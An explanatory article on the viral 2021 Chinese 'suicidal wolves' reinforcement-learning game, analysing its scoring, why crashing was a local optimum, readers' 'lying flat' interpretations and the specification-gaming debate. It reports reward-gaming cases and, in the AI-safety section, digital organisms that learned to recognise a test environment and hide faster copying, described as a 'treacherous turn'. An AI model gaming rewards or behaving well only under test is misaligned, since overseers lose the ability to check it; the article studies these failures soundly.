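# The "Suicidal Wolves" Reinforcement-Learning Game That Went Viral in China

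## The game, its scoring and what the wolves did

In March 2021, a simple computer game about wolves and sheep went viral on the Chinese internet. Its designers had trained a program to steer the wolves by giving it points for catching sheep. Early in training, the wolves began running into boulders, because crashing quickly lost fewer points than a long, failed chase. People called them "suicidal wolves". Many readers related the story to their own exhaustion at work, and others discussed it as an AI safety problem.

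The game's rules and the account of the training come from *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral candidate in international relations at Oxford, translated Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter.

### How a wolf learns

The designers used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes it as an agent learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated attempts at a task. In this game, the agent is the program that controls the wolf, and the reward is points for what it does.

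One round of the game, called an episode, runs until something ends it, such as a crash or a time limit. At each moment the program takes in some description of the situation and picks a move. Its policy is its learned way of making that choice. A good policy for a wolf might amount to heading for the nearest sheep and going around any rock in the way. Nobody writes such a rule into the program. The wolf starts by moving more or less at random, and any skill it gains has to come from training.

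Training depends on the reward function, the rule that turns events in the game into points for the agent. After a batch of play, the training procedure adjusts the policy so that moves that tended to come before high totals become more likely, and those that tended to come before low totals become less likely. The wolf then plays again with the slightly altered policy, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The designers' wishes affect this process only through the points, such as those awarded for catching a sheep.

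A reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise its total reward over the episode, which Dharna and colleagues call "long-term cumulative reward", rather than the points for its next move. It can therefore learn to accept a loss now to avoid a bigger one later. This is ordinarily a strength of the method, but it can also lead a wolf to prefer crashing into a boulder.

### The scoring

Ding lists three rules. The last column of the table converts each of them into seconds of delay, for comparison.

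| Event | Points | Equivalent in seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|
| A wolf catches a sheep | +10 | 100 |
| A wolf runs into a rock | −1 | 10 |
| Each second of delay in catching sheep | −0.1 | 1 |

If *c* is the number of sheep caught, *k* is 1 when the episode ends in a crash and 0 when it does not, and *t* is the length of the episode in seconds, the total for one wolf is:

total = 10*c* − *k* − 0.1*t*

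The formula assumes that the clock runs for the whole episode, which is the simplest reading of Ding's list.

The third rule is a time penalty, a small number of points lost for every second without a catch. Ding does not give the designers' reason for it, but such penalties are common and are usually meant to make agents finish quickly. Without it, a wolf that wandered for several minutes before bumping into a sheep would earn the same ten points as a wolf that ran straight at one. *RLupus* (2021) describes a similar rule in a programmed version of the party game Werewolf, where every player loses one point at the end of each game day so that the agents learn to win quickly. A player there also loses five points for dying and gains or loses 25 depending on whether its group wins. Dying therefore loses a player as many points as five days of play, while a crash in the wolf game loses a wolf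 only as many as ten seconds.

Sample totals show how the three rules work together. They are sums of Ding's figures, assuming that either a crash or a single catch ends the episode.

| What the wolf does | Total |
|---|---|
| Catches a sheep after 10 seconds | +9 |
| Catches a sheep after 30 seconds | +7 |
| Runs into a rock after 2 seconds | −1.2 |
| Chases for 10 seconds and catches nothing | −1 |
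| Chases for 30 seconds and catches nothing | −3 |
| Chases for 60 seconds and catches nothing | −6 |

A catch is by far the best result. Without a catch, an early crash scores better than any chase of more than about twelve seconds. Hitting a rock loses one point but saves a tenth of a point for every second the episode would otherwise have continued. A wolf with no prospect of a catch therefore scores better by crashing whenever more than ten seconds remain. The points it has already lost make no difference, since it cannot win them back either way.

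A wolf with a small chance of success can be in the same position. Suppose a chase takes 30 seconds and ends in a catch one time in ten. The wolf gains an average of one point from catching sheep and loses three for the time, for a total of −2, so an immediate crash at −1 is better. If it catches a sheep one time in five, the two options have the same average score.

### The first training run

According to Sdust, one of the designers, whose account Ding relays, the team first trained the algorithm for 20,000 iterations. The wolves became worse and worse at catching sheep, and the designers found that the wolves had learned to run into the boulders because this lost fewer points than chasing sheep and failing to catch them. Sdust later attributed the problem mainly to too little training, and with more training the wolves did learn to catch sheep.

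Training can make the wolves worse at catching sheep because it optimizes for points rather than catches, and early on the two can move in opposite directions. A wolf that moves almost at random rarely catches anything. Some of its episodes drag on and end with a heavy loss, while others end early against a rock with a light one. Because the crashes score better than the long failures, training makes the moves that led to them more likely, and the average total rises while the number of catches falls. A wolf that crashes within a few seconds also spends less time near sheep, so it probably has fewer lucky catches from which to learn that hunting raises its score. This explanation is a reconstruction from the scoring and from the way such training generally works. Ding's summary gives no counts of catches or crashes and no record of scores over time, and describes the change only as "worse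 and worse".

Ding also does not specify what the designers counted as one of the 20,000 iterations. In reinforcement learning, an iteration can be a single move, a whole episode, or one adjustment of the policy after a batch of episodes. When the designers looked at the results, the wolves had started the game 20,000 times if an iteration was an episode, but far fewer times if it was a single move.

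The word "suicidal" describes an outcome in the game and implies nothing about a state of mind. A wolf that touched a rock lost one point and its episode ended, which also stopped the time penalty. The program's policy steered the wolf towards rocks because doing so had coincided with higher totals. It had no wish to die and no notion of dying. Ding's phrases, that the wolf was "ending its life" or that it "chose" to "kill itself", are the natural way to tell the story, and specialists use similar shorthand. *RLupus* uses the word in the same sense when it explains that the five-point penalty for death in its Werewolf scoring is meant to avoid "a high number of suicides" among the players.

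### The makers and the missing details

Ding calls the people behind the game "researchers" and "game designers" and names only Sdust, which looks like an online handle. Neither of the two newsletter issues that cover the wolves identifies a university or describes the makers as students. SDUST is also the usual abbreviation of Shandong University of Science and Technology, so the game may have come from there, but a handle is weak evidence and Ding does not make the connection. Ding also gives no starting date for the project, which must have existed by March 2021, when the story spread.

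Several technical details are also missing, and some of them affect how far the arithmetic above can be trusted.

- **The algorithm.** Ding mentions a neural network, a layered structure of simple processing units that picks up patterns from data, so the project belongs to what Dharna and colleagues call deep reinforcement learning. The particular algorithm is unknown. It matters because many algorithms count points that come later in an episode for less than points that come at once. If the designers' algorithm did so strongly, the future time penalties would have weighed little and a crash would have been less attractive than the plain sums suggest.
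- **The number of animals.** Ding writes of "the wolf" and "the wolves" by turns. The stated aim of eating as many sheep as possible points to more than one sheep, but there is no figure for either. With several wolves, it would also matter whether each had its own score. The Werewolf game mixes the two arrangements, with penalties for single players and a final reward for the whole group. If the wolves shared one total, a crash by one of them need not have stopped the losses of the rest.
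- **The time limit.** Ding does not give one. It cannot have been ten seconds or less, at least if the reported explanation is right, because a wolf could then have waited for the end of the episode at a cost of no more than one point, and a crash would have saved it nothing.
- **Play after a catch.** Whether the episode went on once a wolf had caught a sheep is unclear. The aim of eating as many sheep as possible suggests that it did. In that case a skilled wolf could earn ten points several times over in one episode. If the first catch ended play, the best possible total was just under ten.

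These gaps do not affect the central point, which depends only on the three scoring rules and the fact that a crash ended the losses. But because of them, nobody could rebuild the game from Ding's summary and expect the same behaviour after the same amount of training. The summary condenses a longer article, so the designers did not necessarily withhold the details it omits.

### How the account reached print

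The story passed through several sources before it reached English readers. The one closest to the origin is a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which Sdust discussed the training. Ding does not date the video, and it is unclear whether Sdust posted it before the story spread or in response to questions afterward. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (AI Era in English) then ran an article on the wolves that included posts from the social network Weibo.

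Ding first mentioned the case in March 2021, in one of four recommended links at the end of ChinAI's *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality*. In two sentences, Ding wrote that the story had gone viral the week before, as reported by Xinzhiyuan, and that the wolf ran into a rock because that "somehow gave more points than not catching any sheep". The note omits the scoring, including the time penalty that explains the behaviour. Without that penalty, a wolf that caught nothing would finish on zero, which is better than the −1 for crashing. The note also doesn't mention that the wolves later improved.

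Twelve issues later, in number 148, Ding made the wolves the main subject and offered a full translation of the Xinzhiyuan article, with help from Zixian Ma on the technical passages. That issue's summary gives the point values, the 20,000 iterations and Sdust's remarks. English sources for these details rely largely on Ding's reading of a single news article and on what a designer said about the project. Ding cites no paper, code or data from the team.

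Dharna and colleagues observe that stories of surprising behaviour in AI systems mostly circulate as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes and are seldom formally documented. For their collection of 26 accounts, they obtained 16 as new firsthand reports from the scientists involved. They drew the rest from public descriptions by the people who did the work, and in some cases wrote to them for details. For the wolves, the closest equivalent to these firsthand accounts is Sdust's video. The scoring rules are the most solid part of the story because they are specific and do produce the incentive Sdust described. The description of how the training went relies on Sdust's word.

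## How Chinese readers understood the wolves

Most of the reactions Ding reports were about work. Xinzhiyuan collected many Weibo posts by people who saw their own burnout in the wolf, and ChinAI quotes two of them in translation. Other readers took the story as a lesson in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Ding writes that the story went viral but gives no count of views or reposts, so its reach and the relative size of the two groups are unknown.

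### The wolf as a tired worker

One Weibo user wrote that the training explained "why so many young people are no longer willing to work hard". Another compared the wolves to temporary workers, who lose "their youth and time" every second. In this comparison, the sheep are promotions, bonuses, a rich and attractive spouse and "the pinnacle of life", none of which the workers will ever reach. Running into the rock stands for choosing to be lazy and "tangping", or lie flat.

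The comparison has some force as an argument about blame. A program has no character, so nobody can accuse it of being spoiled or idle. The designers' rules penalized it for every second it kept trying, rarely rewarded it and attached only a small penalty to quitting, so it learned to quit. If such rules are enough to make a program give up, young people who give up under similar rules need not be lazy either. This makes sense of the first user's remark, which treats the training run as an explanation of how young people behave. The longer post's author is less forgiving and calls the workers lazy.

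People had made the same calculation independently of the game, reasoning that work wasn't worth the effort if it left them with no more money than not working. Goethe-Institut's *The Lying Flat Movement* quotes a Weibo user who complained in November 2018 that people had no money whether or not they worked, so "you might as well stop working and lie flat".

The public mood in early 2021 also helped. A 23-year-old employee of the e-commerce company Pinduoduo had died after collapsing on the way home from work after midnight, and several other deaths on the job were in the news. Caixin Global's *Deaths on the Job Make People Mull the Meaning of Work* (2021), published in February, a few weeks before the wolves spread, reported that many people saw their own situation in the victims' and had begun to ask whether they were giving up their health for very little in return.

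### Lying flat in 2021

Tangping (躺平) means "lying flat". Ding describes it as young people choosing to stop working overtime and rebel against an overly competitive society. The Goethe-Institut adds that people who lie flat do only the bare minimum, ignore expectations about marriage and children, and see moving up in society as unattainable.

The word usually appears together with "involution" (内卷, neijuan), the Chinese term for competition that demands ever more effort for no greater reward. *On Sinopessimism, or Junkies of Futility* (2025) cites the anthropologist Xiang Biao, who defines involution as the experience of being locked in a competition that one knows is meaningless. A scene from the television drama *A Love for Dilemma*, which many viewers shared in 2021, compares involution to a crowded cinema. One person stands up to see better, so the people behind have to stand too. Soon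 the audience is standing on seats and ladders, and everyone watches the film less comfortably than before.

Competition for jobs was real in 2020, when a record 8.74 million university graduates entered the Chinese job market and many industries were hiring fewer people than before. According to Asia Society's *Involution*, employers often exploited those who did find work, knowing they could easily replace anyone who burned out.

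Lying flat became famous through "Lying Flat is Justice", an essay published on 17 April 2021 by a blogger using the name Kind-hearted Traveler. Jacobin's *China’s Downwardly Mobile Millennials Are Throwing in the Towel* (2021) describes the post, which included a picture of the blogger in bed behind drawn curtains. The blogger was unemployed, got by on very little with occasional gig work, and did not envy busy people who waste their lives on unattainable dreams.

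ChinAI linked to Xinzhiyuan's article about the wolves in March, before the essay appeared, so the post about temporary workers probably predates the essay too, unless Xinzhiyuan added it later. The post used a word already circulating online and came close to the essay's main complaint some weeks earlier. By the time Ding's translation introduced the wolves to English readers in detail, tangping was a national controversy. The state news agency Xinhua had published a commentary in May calling the movement a "disgrace". In a speech published in October, Xi Jinping told the country to avoid both involution and lying flat, as The Christian Science Monitor's *All work no play Chinese millennials opt to lie flat instead* reported.

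Official disapproval of lying flat has continued. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports that the video platforms Douyin and Bilibili removed creators known for it, citing unspecified "content violations".

### How well the comparison holds

The comparison closely matches the game's scoring. A worker who expects years of overtime to lead nowhere faces the same kind of choice as an untrained wolf, and can make the same decision without being irrational.

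The comparison fits less well on the chances of success. In the Weibo post nobody ever catches the sheep, but the wolves in the game eventually did after more training. Someone defending hard work could therefore draw the opposite moral from the same story.

More practice solved the wolves' problem, but that ending does not refute the workers, who were complaining in large part about the need for more practice. A wolf's chance of a catch rises with its own skill, and Ding does not mention any contest between wolves. In an involuted job market, a worker's chances depend on how everyone else performs. If all the applicants train harder, the standard rises and the number of good jobs stays the same.

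The program also does not tire. Burnout builds up over months or years, but the wolf lost as many points in the first second of a chase as in the sixtieth, and every new episode started from zero. The designers could run thousands more episodes after the wolf's worst results, while a worker has only a few chances at a career and starts each one older and still tired from the last.

Another difference is who decides what counts as success. The game's designers fixed the wolf's scoring, so a sheep was worth ten points however often the wolf failed to catch one. People who lie flat change what they count as success. The April essay recommended limiting desires and forgetting ambitions. Goethe-Institut draws the same distinction between lying flat and the earlier "Buddhist youth" trend, whose followers protected themselves from disappointment while perhaps still pursuing a path that others had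 laid out for them. The wolf kept to the designers' scoring, which makes it more obedient than the rebel some readers saw in it.

It is also unclear whether quitting carries as small a penalty for a person as it did for the wolf. *The Impact of “Lying Flat” on Psychological Health and Well-being* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used data on Weibo users from 2010 to 2021 and concluded that lying flat reduces life satisfaction and psychological well-being and raises the risk of suicide. Social media data are an indirect measure of how people live, and people who are already unhappy may be the most likely to give up, so unhappiness may partly cause lying flat. Still, the finding counts against treating the rock as a way out that does little harm, and it makes the nickname "suicidal wolves" harder to take as a harmless joke.

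### Later versions of the joke

Chinese workers have often used animals and games to make fun of their own lives. *Office Zootopia* (Zhang, 2024) describes workers frustrated by their career prospects who vent by comparing themselves to animals. Michigan Public (2022) reported on *Exhausted Man*, a video game by the Beijing designer Gao Ming in which the player can lie flat. Many players told Gao that the game was exactly like their daily lives. He thought they kept playing because seeing the absurdity of an exhausting routine gave them some distance from it. The wolves may have appealed to people for the same reason.

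In April 2025, a post on the Chinese programming forum FishC, *AI玩「贪吃蛇」竟训练出「摸鱼大师」悟透「摆烂哲学」*, repeated the joke about a program that gives up, this time with an AI that learned to play Snake and became a "master slacker" with a philosophy of "letting things rot". In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food while avoiding the walls and its own body. The AI lost a point for hitting a wall and gained one for eating a fruit, and it soon settled into going round in circles, which the post compares to retirement.

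The researchers in the story respond like managers, by setting performance targets. They raise the reward for fruit as the snake grows, add points for moving towards food and deduct them for moving away. This works until level 50, when the snake is so long that every move is dangerous, and it starts circling again. Finally, they lay out a fixed route that passes through every square once and returns to its start, and the snake completes the game by following it. The post ends with the question of whether readers would keep striving or lie flat if effort only ever led them into walls.

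The post names no researchers and cites no paper, so it is evidence about the joke and not about how such programs behave. By the start of July 2025 it had only 494 views and 16 replies, several of them the same stock message of thanks. The snake avoids the walls and survives as long as it can, while the wolves ran into rocks to end the episode sooner. The scoring explains the difference, since the Snake story mentions no time penalty and the snake therefore loses no points by circling. Both stories still became jokes about workers who have stopped trying, and in both the program doesn't do its job, whether it dies early or stays alive.

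### The wolves as a lesson in AI safety

Ding had connected the wolves with AI safety from the start. The March issue of ChinAI linked to the story directly after an introduction to AI safety by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner. Ding borrowed the introduction's idea of specification, which means defining a system's goal so that its behaviour matches what its operators intend, and offered the wolves as a "funny (and slightly disturbing)" example of getting this wrong.

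The later issue of ChinAI reports that the wolves set off a lot of discussion of AI safety in China. Ding's example is a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, that collects 28 cases of AI systems behaving unpredictably. The case Ding retells from it doesn't involve wolves or reinforcement learning.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect their faster copying and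 the system did not delete them.

Ofria then varied the test inputs as in the normal environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

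Lehman and colleagues had published this example in English in 2018, before it appeared as number 26 in the Chinese list. Carl Shulman noticed it there and told Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk. In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, posted on 23 April, Muehlhauser (2021) presented it as a real case of a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well under test and shows its real tendencies later. Muehlhauser credits only "a Chinese social media post" and does not mention the wolves. Ding, who found the Zhihu thread through Muehlhauser's article, identifies it as that Chinese post.

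Ding suggests that the wolves prompted the thread. The dates are consistent with this, since the story spread in March and the thread existed by 23 April. But the thread could also be older, and people rediscovered it when the wolves became popular.

### Was AI safety going viral?

Ding used the episode to answer a question ChinAI's readers had often asked, whether Chinese people talk about technical AI safety at all. He wrote, "Yes, and moreover, it's gone viral." Ding was interested in how Americans imagined Chinese opinion, and four issues earlier, ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* had examined the views of Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on how Chinese people think about AI.

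The "yes" is well founded because it requires little evidence. A list of 28 examples counts as discussion of the subject, and some readers of the wolf story also questioned how the designers had set up the rewards, which is a technical safety question whether or not they called it one.

The claim about going viral is weaker. The wolves did go viral, but both Weibo posts that Ding quotes are about jobs, and people can share a joke about overtime without thinking about how engineers specify goals. Ding gives no readership figures for the Zhihu thread. The thread's best-known example came from research published in English, so it is better evidence that Chinese readers followed the field than that Chinese researchers were working in it.

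Firmer evidence of technical work in China came later. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese-language survey from Peking University of research on making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. It is meant to be accessible to beginners and organises the field around four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. The survey shows sustained academic interest in the problem the wolves illustrated, but it appeared three years after them and is little evidence of what the public was discussing in 2021.

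## Was the scoring at fault, or was the training too short?

Some readers blamed the scoring. Ding largely agrees, and in ChinAI calls the wolves a "misspecified" system. Sdust blamed the short first training run, because the wolves improved once the team trained them for more iterations.

Both explanations are partly right. Under the designers' scoring, hunting was the best strategy for a wolf that could hunt, but the wolves started out unable to, and while that was so they scored best by crashing.

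### When a crash scores better than a chase

An immediate crash, at −1, beats any fruitless chase of more than 10 seconds. For a wolf that sometimes succeeds, the answer also depends on the time limit and on how long a catch takes. ChinAI gives neither figure, so the following example assumes a limit of 20 seconds and a catch that comes after 10 seconds and ends the episode. A successful chase then scores +9 and a failed one −2. If *p* is the chance of a catch, a chase scores on average

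9*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 2

This is better than −1 when *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. A wolf that succeeds in one chase out of twenty averages −1.45 and would do better to crash, while one that succeeds in one out of five averages +0.2 and should keep hunting.

The break-even chance rises quickly with the time limit, here still with a catch at 10 seconds.

| Time limit | Score for a failed chase | Chance of a catch needed to beat a crash |
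|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −1 | any chance above zero |
| 20 seconds | −2 | 9% |
| 30 seconds | −3 | 17% |
| 60 seconds | −6 | 33% |
| 120 seconds | −12 | 52% |

A longer limit gives the wolf more time to find a sheep, but it also makes failure more expensive.

These sums count every second equally. If the algorithm multiplied later points by 0.9 for each second of delay, a wolf would lose only about 0.88 points in a failed 20-second chase, and even an endless chase would lose it no more than a crash. The time penalty can therefore explain the crashes only if the designers' algorithm discounted later points less steeply than that.

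*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a similar calculation to check reward functions for self-driving cars. It finds how likely a car must be to complete a trip rather than crash for driving to score the same, on average, as staying idle. Under one reward function, driving scored better than idling as long as the car completed more than one trip for every three crashes. At that rate, the car would crash about once every 0.83 kilometres, so the calculation exposes a fault in the scoring before anyone trains a car with it.

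The same check supports the wolves' critics. The designers presumably wanted a wolf with a 5% chance of catching a sheep to try, but in the 20-second example that wolf scores better by crashing.

### Hunting is still the best policy

The scoring works as intended for a skilled wolf. A wolf that always catches a sheep after 10 seconds scores ten points more than one that crashes. Even a slow wolf should hunt, because a guaranteed catch after *t* seconds scores 10 − 0.1*t*, which stays above −1 until *t* reaches 110.

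A time penalty can be so large that heading for a bad ending becomes the best policy. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describe a robot on a small grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. The robot sometimes slips sideways, so passing near the bad exit is risky. If the robot loses 0.04 points per step, the best policy takes a longer route to stay away from the bad exit. If it loses more than about 1.63 points per step, the best policy from the starting square heads straight for the bad exit because it is closer. More training would not change that robot's behaviour, since leaving by the bad exit scores best.

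The wolves' time penalty was 0.1 points per second. It would have had to be more than 1.1 points per second, eleven times as large, for a crash to score better than a guaranteed catch after 10 seconds.

### How a wolf gets stuck

Crashing is probably a local optimum in this game, meaning a policy that beats all similar policies but not the best possible one. A simple model shows why. Suppose a wolf crashes at once in a share *q* of its episodes and chases in the rest. Its average score is

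−*q* + (1 − *q*)(11*p* − 2)

If a wolf has a 5% chance of a catch when it chases, it averages −1.45 by always chasing, about −1.23 by crashing half the time, and −1 by always crashing. Crashing more often always raises the average score, so training pushes the policy towards crashing.

Once the wolf crashes every time, no small change raises its score. An occasional chase lowers the average, and hunting slightly better makes no difference if it never hunts. To do better, the wolf would have to both hunt more often and raise its chance of a catch above 9%.

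Crashing also deprives the wolf of practice at catching sheep. If each chase has a 5% chance of success, a wolf that always chases catches a sheep about once in 20 episodes. A wolf that chases in only one episode out of a hundred catches one about every 2,000 episodes. If the designers' 20,000 iterations were episodes, the wolf that rarely chases would catch about ten sheep in the whole run, instead of about a thousand.

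The wolf can still learn to hunt. Training methods usually keep some randomness in an agent's moves, so it continues to chase now and then. Its chance of a catch also varies between episodes. When a sheep is directly in front of it, even a clumsy wolf may catch it more than 9% of the time, and training will then favour the chase. What the wolf learns from chasing nearby sheep can carry over to more distant ones. This plausibly explains how longer training helped, although nobody has published a record of the wolves' progress that would confirm it.

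*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore that also lists badly chosen rewards, describes a similar trap in the video game *Road Runner*. Agents learned to die at a precise moment in the first level, which let them replay part of it and earn more points than on the second level. The researchers who reported this called it a local optimum that would never trap a human player.

### What the later training shows

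The essay distinguishes a wrong reward function from flaws elsewhere in the training. Those flaws may slow an agent down or hold it in a local optimum for a while. When the reward function is wrong, a better learning algorithm makes the result worse, because the agent becomes more effective at pursuing the wrong objective. By this test, the wolves' improvement supports Sdust, because more training should have made them crash more reliably if crashing had been the best way to score.

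The evidence that the training was too short is limited because little is known about the later training. ChinAI does not give the number of iterations, the catch rate or the final score. It also does not mention any change to the point values, and Sdust's explanation implies that the team left them unchanged. If the designers also adjusted the penalties, the improvement would be weak evidence that longer training helped.

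Sdust's remedy of longer training also doesn't rule out the scoring as a cause. A wolf may need more training because the early reward for crashing taught it the wrong behavior. With different penalties, 20,000 iterations might have been enough.

The programmer Alex Irpan, whom the essay quotes, blamed the scoring in a similar case that he heard about secondhand. His coworker was training an agent to navigate a room, and an episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards were hard to earn, so the agent learned to leave quickly. Irpan called the final policy "suicidal" and attributed it to improperly defined rewards. He does not mention any attempt to train the agent for longer. The wolves' behavior might also have been blamed on the scoring if their designers had stopped after the first run.

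### Possible repairs

The designers could have changed the scoring, the training or both. The table shows several fixes applied to the earlier example, which has a 20-second limit and a catch after 10 seconds.

| Change | Immediate crash | Failed chase | Catch | When chasing beats crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −2 | +9 | above a 9% chance of a catch |
| Crash costs 2 points | −2 | −2 | +9 | at any chance above zero |
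| Crash costs 5 points | −5 | −2 | +9 | always |
| Time penalty halved | −1 | −1 | +9.5 | at any chance above zero |
| No time penalty | −1 | 0 | +10 | always |
| Play continues after a crash | −3 | −2 | +9 | always |
| More exploration or longer training | −1 | −2 | +9 | above a 9% chance of a catch |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | −1 | +10 | above a 9% chance of a catch |

A larger crash penalty would remove the advantage of crashing early. Two points are enough here because the wolf then loses as many points by crashing as it does from 20 seconds of delay. With a 60-second limit, the penalty would need to be six points. A penalty much larger than necessary can teach the wolf to stand still, because a clumsy wolf running around will sometimes hit a rock by accident. Suppose 3% of chases end in a catch and 20% end in an accidental crash after 10 seconds. With a two-point penalty, chasing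 averages −1.87 points, slightly better than the −2 for standing still. With a five-point penalty, it averages −2.47, so standing still is better.

Peter Whidden ran into a related problem with an agent that played *Pokémon*, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Whidden added a penalty for losing battles, and the agent learned not to press the "continue" button after a loss.

Halving the time penalty has the same effect on the wolves' choice as doubling the crash penalty. Removing the time penalty also removes the reason to hurry, since a catch after 19 seconds then scores as much as a catch after five. When Gao's robot loses almost no points per step, its best policy avoids every risk of the bad exit, even if the robot bumps into a wall many times first. Multiplying all three of the wolves' point values by the same number would not help, because the totals would keep the same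 order.

If the game continued after a wolf hit a rock, the wolf would still lose a point but would save no time by crashing. In the example, it would finish on −3 if it then caught nothing. This change would remove the incentive to crash without altering the designers' three point values.

The designers could have increased exploration, which means trying moves that the current policy does not favour. If they made the wolf chase in one episode out of ten, and each chase had a 5% chance of success, it would catch a sheep about every 200 episodes, ten times as often as if it chased in one episode out of a hundred. Each of these chases would score 0.45 points less on average than a crash. Making the wolf's moves more random could work less well, since random moves also lead into rocks.

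Sdust described fixing the problem by training for longer. This requires only more computing time and no new scoring rule, but it depends on the wolf still chasing occasionally. A wolf that has almost stopped may take a very long time to recover.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. For the wolves, the obvious choice is a bonus for getting closer to a sheep. Such bonuses can easily change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses one point per step and gains 100 at its destination. If the designer adds three points for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains two points and a step back loses one. The bicycle can then gain points forever by going back and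 forth or round in circles, without ever arriving. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle did circle its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper Klassen's slides explain, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher in more promising situations. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives an additional reward of

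*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later points count in full. Moving to a better situation earns points and moving back loses them, so going in circles gains nothing. The theorem guarantees that the old and new rewards have the same best policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the game, any other kind of added reward, apart from simple rescaling, may change the best policy.

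A suitable potential for the wolf would be −0.1 times the number of seconds it needs to reach the nearest sheep. A wolf ten seconds away starts with a potential of −1. Each second spent running straight at a stationary sheep raises the potential by 0.1, which cancels the time penalty. A wolf that stands still loses 0.1 points per second, and one that runs directly away loses 0.2. The wolf therefore gets useful feedback before its first catch.

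The repair's guarantee protects the best policy, but it also preserves the wolf's incentive to crash while it is a poor hunter. With γ equal to 1, the potential must be zero at every ending, including a crash, so the additional rewards over an episode always add up to −Φ at the start, which is one point for this wolf. Every total in the example rises by one. A crash scores 0, a failed chase −1 and a catch +10, so chasing still needs a 9% chance of success to beat crashing. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to every policy, good or bad.

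Shaping could still help by teaching the wolf to hunt sooner, so that it passes 9% before it settles on crashing. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping affects learning in the same way as giving the agent better initial estimates of how many points each move will lead to. A shaped wolf in effect begins training with a rough idea that being near sheep is good, so although shaping adds points to the game, it acts more like a head start in training than a correction to the scoring.

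### What would settle the dispute

The designers' code would show the time limit, the discounting and exactly what ended an episode. Comparing the versions used for the first and later runs would show whether the team changed anything besides the amount of training.

The learning curves, which plot results against training time, would test the local-optimum explanation. If it is right, the average score should have risen towards −1 in the first run while catches fell, and both should have risen later. If the score did not improve during the first run, the wolves were probably not learning to crash for points, and some other fault would have to explain their poor hunting.

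Neither record could show how the same wolves would have done under different penalties. Finding out would require training new wolves from scratch, varying the penalties and the training length separately. A simple experiment would compare the original one-point crash penalty with a two-point penalty, at 20,000 iterations and again at whatever larger number the team eventually used. If the time limit were longer than 20 seconds, the larger penalty would have to rise with it. Each combination would need many runs, because a few lucky early catches could decide whether a wolf gets stuck.

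If the wolves with the larger penalty learned to hunt within 20,000 iterations and the original wolves did not, the critics would be right that the scoring caused the delay. If both groups failed at 20,000 and succeeded later, Sdust would be right that the first run was too short. The original wolves might also stop crashing in some of the long runs but not in others, in which case the designers' success with longer training was partly luck.

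## Does the case count as specification gaming?

Whether the case counts depends on the definition. The definition DeepMind researchers published in 2020 is broad enough to include the wolves. Stricter definitions also require a high score, so they would treat the crashes as poor play rather than specification gaming. A wolf that crashed finished with about −1, while a good hunter could earn nine points or more.

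### What the definitions require

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of lifting it.

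The wolves fit this description in several ways. Their designers wanted them to eat sheep, but the wolves learned from the points to do something that caught none. The scoring rules worked as written. Krakovna and colleagues also use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, which are extra points that guide an agent. In that sense, the specification included the time penalty, the small penalty for hitting a rock and the end of the episode after a crash, which together produced behaviour that nobody wanted.

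The word "satisfies" makes the case hard to classify. The robot arm collected the reward by flipping the block. If the wolves' objective was to finish with as many points as possible, a wolf that ended on −1 did not satisfy it, but only lost fewer points than it would have by chasing sheep badly.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that gaming is a good sign for someone who develops learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to score, but a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked. The crashing wolves would have disappointed both, since they neither caught sheep nor scored well.

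The article also attributes gaming to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and adds that a very good algorithm may find an unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, for example, the agent received points for hitting green blocks along the track, so the best policy changed from finishing the race to circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Under the wolves' scoring, however, hunting remained the best policy.

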